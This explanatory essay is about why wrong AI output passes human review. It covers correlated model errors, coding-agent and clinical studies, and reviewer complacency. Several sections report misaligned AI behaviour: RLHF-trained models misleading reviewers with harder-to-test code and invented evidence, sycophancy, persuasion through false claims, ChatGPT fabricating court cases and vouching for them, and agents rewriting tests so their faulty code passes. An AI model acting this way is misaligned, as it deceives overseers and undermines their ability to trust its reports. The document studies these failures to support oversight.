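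The derivation fails if the models' errors are not independent. Three copies of one model would always agree, so c would be 1 for every pair and each copy would appear perfect, however often it was wrong.

Agreement can also make models look more accurate than they are when they share only some of their errors. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. Each pair would agree on 73% of questions, instead of the 58% expected if their errors were independent, and the calculation would put each model's accuracy at 84%. Adding a fourth model might expose the problem, because four accuracies would then have to account for six agreement rates. But if the fourth model had the same accuracy and shared errors to the same degree, all six rates would be 73%, the same as for four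 independent models with 84% accuracy.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened substantially more often between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes may be ones that other accurate models also make.

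Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models with downloadable weights judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to models' internal activity and found average correlations of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.26, both would accept 2.2% of false claims, more than four times the rate for independent errors.

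Choosing models from different families made little difference to how many false claims both models accepted. With one type of classifier, the share was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another, it was slightly higher between families than within them. The models' individual error rates varied a lot and mattered about as much as the correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' text answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

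Adding more models does not remove errors that they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. The number of independent votes they are worth is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect that to happen on fewer than one item.

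*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found even closer agreement on particular wrong answers. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models are unlikely to fully explain the vote's lower accuracy, because a majority of 15 independent models would have been right about 95% of the time even if each model had been right only 70% of the time.

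Forecasts seem to overlap even more, though the figure is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from chance in the outcomes rather than shared mistakes. If three good forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, all three are off by the same amount. The human figures come from other research, so differences between the questions may also explain part of the gap.

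### Contradictions

An adviser that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and a user can notice this without knowing the truth. Suppose the user asks the adviser from the earlier example the same question twice, and its errors are independent. Two matching answers should raise trust from 0.60 to 0.71, and two different answers should lower it to 0.35. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, where a reliable source is always right, one contradiction reduces trust to zero. But a language model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, in which case its consistency is no evidence that it is right.

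Asking about both a claim and its opposite is a harder test. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", exactly one of which is true. If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of errors the models share.

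The true number of errors can be much higher than the number the check reveals. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in ten pairs out of 100. In six of those pairs they both accept the true statement as well, so the check reveals the error. In the other four they both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. The check is least useful for models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

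## Why wrong AI output passes inspection

Comparing several models' answers can show how often each is wrong, but a person reviewing an AI's work usually has to judge one output at a time. Unless the reviewer already knows the right answer and can compare the output with it, they need a test that would give a different result if the output were wrong.

### Tests that can fail

In one task from *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of coding agents by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), participants had an AI agent write code to total a member's charges. The code was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds too. The table uses invented amounts to show what three tests of this code would find.

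| Test input | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test can reveal the fault, because the first two give the same result whether or not the code handles refunds properly. A reviewer therefore learns nothing about refunds by repeating the first two.

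Let e be the chance that an output is wrong before the test, and d the chance that the test reveals an error if there is one. If correct outputs always pass, then

chance that an output is wrong after passing = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If 20% of outputs are wrong and a test reveals 90% of those errors, 2.4% of the outputs that pass will still be wrong. If the test reveals half of the errors, 11% of the outputs that pass will be wrong. If it reveals none, the figure stays at 20%, although the reviewer may feel reassured.

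Rereading an output usually reveals little or nothing about whether it is correct, because a fluent mistake reads as smoothly as a correct answer. Rereading can expose a contradiction within the output, but otherwise the reader needs something to compare it with. For example, a programmer could find the refund error by checking the billing code against the written requirements, without running the code.

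### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

The billing task was one of six short Python tasks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. For each task, the 36 participants asked a coding agent for a function, and the agent wrote it directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements. Before they could submit a task, the code had to pass automated checks whose contents they could not see. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

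Each participant got correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, a fault the researchers call a silent defect. Participants readily dealt with the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Test that would reveal it | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
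|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges back-to-back classes | Two classes that share a boundary | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading listed | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
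| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in both forms | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The share of defects that participants fixed varied ninefold between tasks, but their average confidence that the code met all the requirements stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect. On average, they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it.

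In 65 of the 71 cases, these people did more than the required checks, such as running the code or asking the agent about it. The researchers reviewed each case to find where the checking had stopped too soon.

| What happened | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that the code did not have | 5 |
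| Produced a result that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

In the first three groups, 34 cases in all, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. One said they had run the test cases and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". But another participant noticed that the supplied example for the tags task contained no mixed-case tags, tried some and saw the code fail. A common generic check was to ask the agent to "check the code", which leaves the choice of test to the same system that missed the problem.

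People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. On a five-point scale, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Some of that time must have been spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that a longer inspection would have found more defects.

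After the first three tasks, participants saw their results. In the second round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check beyond the task's requirements, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for part of the improvement. Seeing the results also made participants more wary, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions", whereas programmers at work get no such hint.

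The 39% figure would have been quite different with six other defects. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The breakdown of the failures probably generalizes better than the rate, because the same problem arises whenever a reviewer has to guess what might be wrong before deciding what to test.

### How training for approval can hide errors

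The researchers planted the defects in that study, but training might also produce errors that are hard to spot. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a language model more useful. People rate or compare its outputs, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve some wrong outputs, training can increase approval either by making the language model right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing.

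Suppose a model is right half the time, and reviewers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% of its answers overall. If training raises the model's accuracy to 75%, the approval rate rises to 70%. If training leaves accuracy at 50% but makes reviewers approve 60% of the wrong answers, the approval rate also rises to 70%. A developer who looks only at the approval rate can't tell these two outcomes apart.

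Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on people's judgements of this task. They rewarded the programming model for code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

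They then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge outputs from before and after the training. Reviewers had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and did not know which version of the model they were judging. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers compared how often reviewers approved each version's output on problems that both versions had got wrong.

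| | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Incorrect judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. Reviewers weren't getting lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them after the training than before it.

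Training made the errors harder to find, most clearly in the programs. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, even when they did worse on the full set of tests for the problem. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set and got past the reviewer, while the original model's program passed 58% and did not. The programs also became harder to read, which pushed reviewers towards the simple tests that the model had learned to pass. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument.

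### A challenge to the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether its answers were correct.

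Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information explains much of the original failure to improve, but the newer model or the reasoning step also mattered.

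Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies with limited computing power also cut long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates human reviewers who have no time to read it. The second point is a reasonable description of hurried reviewers. But the original paper presented the training as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation, so readers could not judge how ordinary the conditions were.

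The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models more than it weakens the measurements of human judgement, because reviewers did approve more wrong outputs after the training, whatever the cause. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of errors in their repaired version were easier or harder to spot. They also did not retrain the programming model. Its training program cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

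Later studies support parts of the argument without repeating the test on human reviewers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about products for sale, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related mechanism. If the people who compare answers favour those that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training then strengthens the AI's tendency to agree.

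*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers rewarded small language models only for persuading another AI in games based on records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. After 100 training steps, the models used false information and misrepresentation much more, especially when the other AI was harder to persuade. Approval-based training rewards persuasion less directly, and a person might not fall for the same claims as an AI.

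### Longer explanations

A model can sound more reliable than it is without special training. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

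The researchers used a score called the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 when they saw the models' usual explanations. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

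In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and most confident in those with long ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the statements without reasons.

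People did respond to expressions of doubt. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' ratings followed the model's accuracy more closely. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subjects to make use of a warning. They gave the AI's answer in 82% of their responses. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

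### What expertise adds

Experts have more of the knowledge that Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked, and that knowledge helps them catch errors. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

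An earlier experiment with radiologists found the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results.

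| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' ratings when the AI's suggestion was correct. It mattered when the suggestion was wrong, but even then the most experienced group was right less than half the time. A hospital that judged its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would therefore be unable to tell which of them could catch the AI's mistakes.

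The drops in the table overstate how much the wrong suggestions misled radiologists, because radiologists who got a wrong suggestion also went without the help of a right one. Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI system, so its 30% error rate in the later cases may be very different from a real product's.

Physicians trained in AI also made more mistakes when a language model gave them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional medical resources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations that half of the physicians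 received.

Physicians whose AI recommendations were all sound named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the difference between these averages understates the effect of each error. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the others was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so some probably never saw the errors.

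The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It does show that training and access to other sources were not enough to protect them from the flawed advice. Physicians had to doubt a diagnosis before they would think to look it up.

### Fabricated court citations

In 2023, the passenger's lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit against an airline in a federal court in New York, filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer can check whether a decision exists by looking up its citation in a legal database, which takes a minute or two. The airline's lawyers did so and could not find the cases.

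Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real. It replied that they were and that he could find them in well-known legal databases. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, so he had seen no reason to check.

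The practice continued despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI had invented, and by November 2025 it had more than 500 entries from around the world. It includes only cases in which somebody noticed. Looking up a citation catches only the crudest errors. If an AI cites a real decision for something the court never held, the lawyer will find the decision but has to read it to see the mistake.

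A citation shows readers where to check a claim, but it can also make them less likely to do so. Careful human authors normally check the sources they cite, so readers used to such authors may assume that somebody has already checked the sources in AI output.

### Agents that tamper with tests

AI agents can make inspection harder by tampering with the evidence, for example by rewriting a test so that their own faulty code passes. Cheating is also harder to catch when it is rare. If an agent cheats in half its runs, a reviewer who inspects ten will almost certainly encounter cheating, and needs to notice it only once to become suspicious. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, a reviewer who inspects 50 has about a 60% chance of encountering no cheating, however careful the inspection.

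## Why people check less as they go on

Checking takes time, and that time is harder to justify the less a reviewer expects to find. A reviewer who has inspected 50 of an agent's runs and found nothing wrong has less reason to inspect the next 50. People may check less because it seems sensible given what they have seen, but when errors are hidden, this can be a mistake that they have no way of noticing.

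### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

believed error rate × catch rate × harm > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, the reviewer detects 30% of wrong outputs (the catch rate), and an error that gets through takes 60 minutes to fix (the harm). Checking then saves time on average if the AI's error rate is above 2 / (0.3 × 60), or about 11%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, each 2-minute check avoids an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 3.6 minutes of repair, so the reviewer should keep checking.

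But the reviewer sees an error rate of only 6%, which is the true error rate (20%) multiplied by the catch rate (30%). A reviewer who mistakes this for the AI's true error rate will think that a check saves only 0.06 × 0.3 × 60 ≈ 1.1 minutes, and will stop checking.

This reviewer has counted the catch rate twice, because the 6% already leaves out the errors that the checks missed. Someone who added up the time their checks had saved would get the right answer, 0.06 × 60 = 3.6 minutes. The mistake comes from forming separate impressions of how often the AI is wrong and how hard its errors are to find.

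Even a reviewer who avoids that mistake can misjudge a better check. Suppose a thorough check takes 8 minutes and catches 90% of errors. If the true error rate is 20%, it saves 10.8 minutes on average, for a net gain of 2.8 minutes, compared with 1.6 for the quick check. But a reviewer who believes the error rate is 6% would expect it to save only 3.2 minutes, far less than the 8 it takes. The thorough check is worthwhile because it catches errors that the quick one misses and that the reviewer has therefore never seen.

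### How a wrong belief can last

A reviewer who starts with an accurate belief about the AI's error rate can come to underestimate it by checking outputs. Suppose they believe the AI is wrong 20% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen 4 errors in 20 outputs. They update this belief as in the Beta model, weighting successes and failures equally, and count every output that passes a check as correct. After 35 checks, they will typically have caught two errors and missed five. Their believed error rate will then be (4 + 2) / (20 + 35), or 11%, which is about the point at which checking no longer seems worthwhile.

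Once reviewers stop checking, their estimate of the AI's error rate is unlikely to change, because they no longer learn whether its outputs were right. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate will keep checking and can discover the mistake, but one who underestimates it will stop checking and won't discover it. Even a reviewer who was right to stop may not notice if the error rate later rises, for example from 5% to 20% because users give the AI harder tasks.

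People discover some errors later, when a customer complains or a program crashes. This limits the trap only for errors that cause visible problems and that someone traces back to the AI. The checking rule also undervalues checks, since each one provides evidence about the outputs the reviewer has not checked.

The example assumes that when people check an answer and find no error, they take this as evidence that the AI was right. Jones and colleagues found that participants did not come to rely more on an assistant whose errors stayed hidden, but these participants had no independent way to check its answers.

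### Experience with a diagnostic aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, propose a similar loop in which good advice raises trust, people put less effort into checking, and the absence of bad consequences reinforces the habit. To test this, they had 88 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Students could check the diagnosis against readings such as gas flows. They had to click to display each reading, so the researchers knew which ones each student had viewed.

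Half the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half saw only correct ones until the end. The aid then gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had seen the early failure, 4.5% accepted this final diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, and the others looked at 92.0%. Trust recovered from the early failure after about 20 correct diagnoses, but checking stayed high throughout.

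These results are better evidence that seeing the aid fail keeps people checking than that repeated success gradually makes them stop. Students who had seen no failure came to trust the aid more, but their checking did not measurably decline. Students were also no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. However, the longer sessions lasted only about two hours, and people at work have months to form habits.

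In another experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues did see those with an aid check less over time, but mostly in a sensible way. The students stopped looking at readings that were useful but not essential, and still looked at more than 90% of the essential ones. But for the most complex faults, which took a lot of work to verify, students whose aid also carried out the repairs tended to skip necessary steps. This fits the checking rule, under which people should check less when checking takes more work.

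People are more likely to notice an aid's failure if they have seen it fail before than if they have only been warned that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a similar simulation with 24 students. The researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail. For half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers made sure that these students knew. When the aid later failed to raise an alarm, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. At the next missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one miss seems to have been enough to make the warned-only group more watchful.

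The lesson did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of all participants accepted a wrong one at the end. In Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant, by contrast, distrust of one function of a pump spread to another. Bahner and colleagues had only about a dozen students in each group, so they could have missed a small spread of distrust, but seeing one kind of error evidently doesn't always make people look for others.

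### Lapses of attention

People can also check without taking in what they see. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the 88-person experiment, five had looked at every reading they needed. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, although the display had shown that it was much lower. The checking rule does not explain this behaviour, because these students had already taken the time to check but did not benefit from it.

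Lapses like these are one form of complacency, which researchers define as poor monitoring by people who assume that a machine is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure how complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people steered and managed the fuel by hand in a flight simulator while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions that the software missed. The share of malfunctions that the software caught stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

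After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose software varied in reliability. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report for the US Navy, describes what is apparently the first of these experiments, with 24 people. Participants were catching more than 80% of failures after 40 minutes when reliability varied. With constant reliability, their detection rate stayed low and did not fully recover even when the software stopped working altogether.

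People may have partly chosen to check less. In the 1993 paper, people detected failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task, so the other tasks must have drawn their attention away. But in the Navy report, people whose automation varied in reliability watched the gauges more closely than the others did, with no measurable loss in steering or fuel management. The people who watched less closely therefore seem to have gained nothing by it.

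Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention optimally will sometimes be looking elsewhere. Showing that a reviewer checks too little means comparing their checking with what the task requires, as the studies of the diagnostic aid did.

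### Rare errors and hidden errors

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in images, a task similar to screening baggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They gave up the search sooner when tools were rare.

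Some of those misses may have happened because people had got used to pressing "no" too quickly. This would explain why Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed few rare targets if they could correct their last answer. However, Wolfe's group used more realistic baggage images and found that many misses remained even when people could correct themselves.

Errors that are frequent but hidden may affect reviewers in the same way as rare ones. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested it on people reviewing AI output. If people search less when they seldom find errors, an AI that is often wrong in ways that are hard to spot could reduce their searching as much as one that is rarely wrong. Reviewers who search less will catch an even smaller share of the errors, and the AI will seem even more reliable.

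One experiment suggests that people search differently when they believe they have missed targets. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, Jeremy Schwark and colleagues (2012) told some participants that they had missed targets when they had not. These participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

The flight-simulator experiment offers weaker support. Some people had software that consistently missed two of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period, and others had software that consistently missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in how well the two groups detected the malfunctions their software missed. Malfunctions that nobody noticed corrected themselves after ten seconds, so a person who caught 30% of the seven would have known about roughly two, as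 many as someone who caught every one missed by the better software. But each group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

### Trust and checking outside the control room

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people from an industrial research lab corrected plans that a language model had drawn up for a team of AI agents. The agents had to answer questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. Early in a session, participants often recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results. In the second half, they checked less and accepted answers that looked plausible. Meanwhile, their average trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7.

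The two trust ratings are not comparable, however. Before the study, participants rated whether they trusted language models to give accurate information. Afterwards, they rated whether they had trusted two particular editing features to make appropriate changes. He and colleagues also observed the decline in checking but did not count checks, and they attribute it to fatigue and to people rushing to finish. Visits lasted up to nearly three hours, and a tired person may find the same check harder. The study therefore does not show that growing trust made people check less. A lack of errors to find does not explain the decline, since about a third of the final answers were wrong.

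People who trust chatbots more do not necessarily report checking less. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. About two-thirds agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot's answers but added, "i always check the response."

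This result rules out a strong tendency for trusting users to report less checking, but not a weak one. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may overstate how much they check. It surveyed people only once, so it cannot show whether they check less as they gain experience.

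The checking rule suggests why trust might be a poor guide to how much people check. People can trust an AI and still check it when an error would be serious or checking is easy. In the survey, 68% said they always verified factual content, but only 37% said they always verified creative ideas, which often have no wrong answer to catch. Checking can also raise trust when the answers turn out to be right. If some people check less because they trust the AI and others trust it because they have checked, the two effects could cancel out in a survey.

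### What experienced Claude Code users do

Usage records avoid the problem of people overstating how much they check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent run without approvals. People with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions entirely without approvals, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions.

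More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which beginners approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the rate rose by about four percentage points from a low starting level.

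People who approve fewer actions one by one may be directing their attention better. Someone who has to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading them, so ending those approvals may remove little real checking. People should also intervene less if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

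But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while those who have turned approvals off have to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if people were stopping fewer bad actions overall. People also interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to give context or corrections in only about 3% of turns, though they could have corrected the agent after it had finished.

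The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product more than how individuals change. The data on approvals come from accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent would have been less likely to reach that number.

Oversight was also less common on harder work. In a separate sample of actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A long task has too many steps for a person to approve each one, so a reviewer might reasonably check less often and cover more work each time. The records don't show whether people did that, and some customers may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

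In Anthropic's data, experienced users give up step-by-step approval more often than new users. They may have become less vigilant or better at supervising, but Anthropic does not report how many of the agent's errors users missed, so we cannot tell which.

### When reviewers lose the skill to check

People who stop checking may also become worse at it. Suppose the reviewer in the first example stops for a year and their catch rate falls from 30% to 15%. A 2-minute check now saves time overall only if the error rate is above 2 / (0.15 × 60), or 22%. The AI is still wrong 20% of the time, so although stopping was a mistake, checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time until they regain the skill.

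The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites falling detection after AI-assisted colonoscopy as consistent with skills fading through lack of use.

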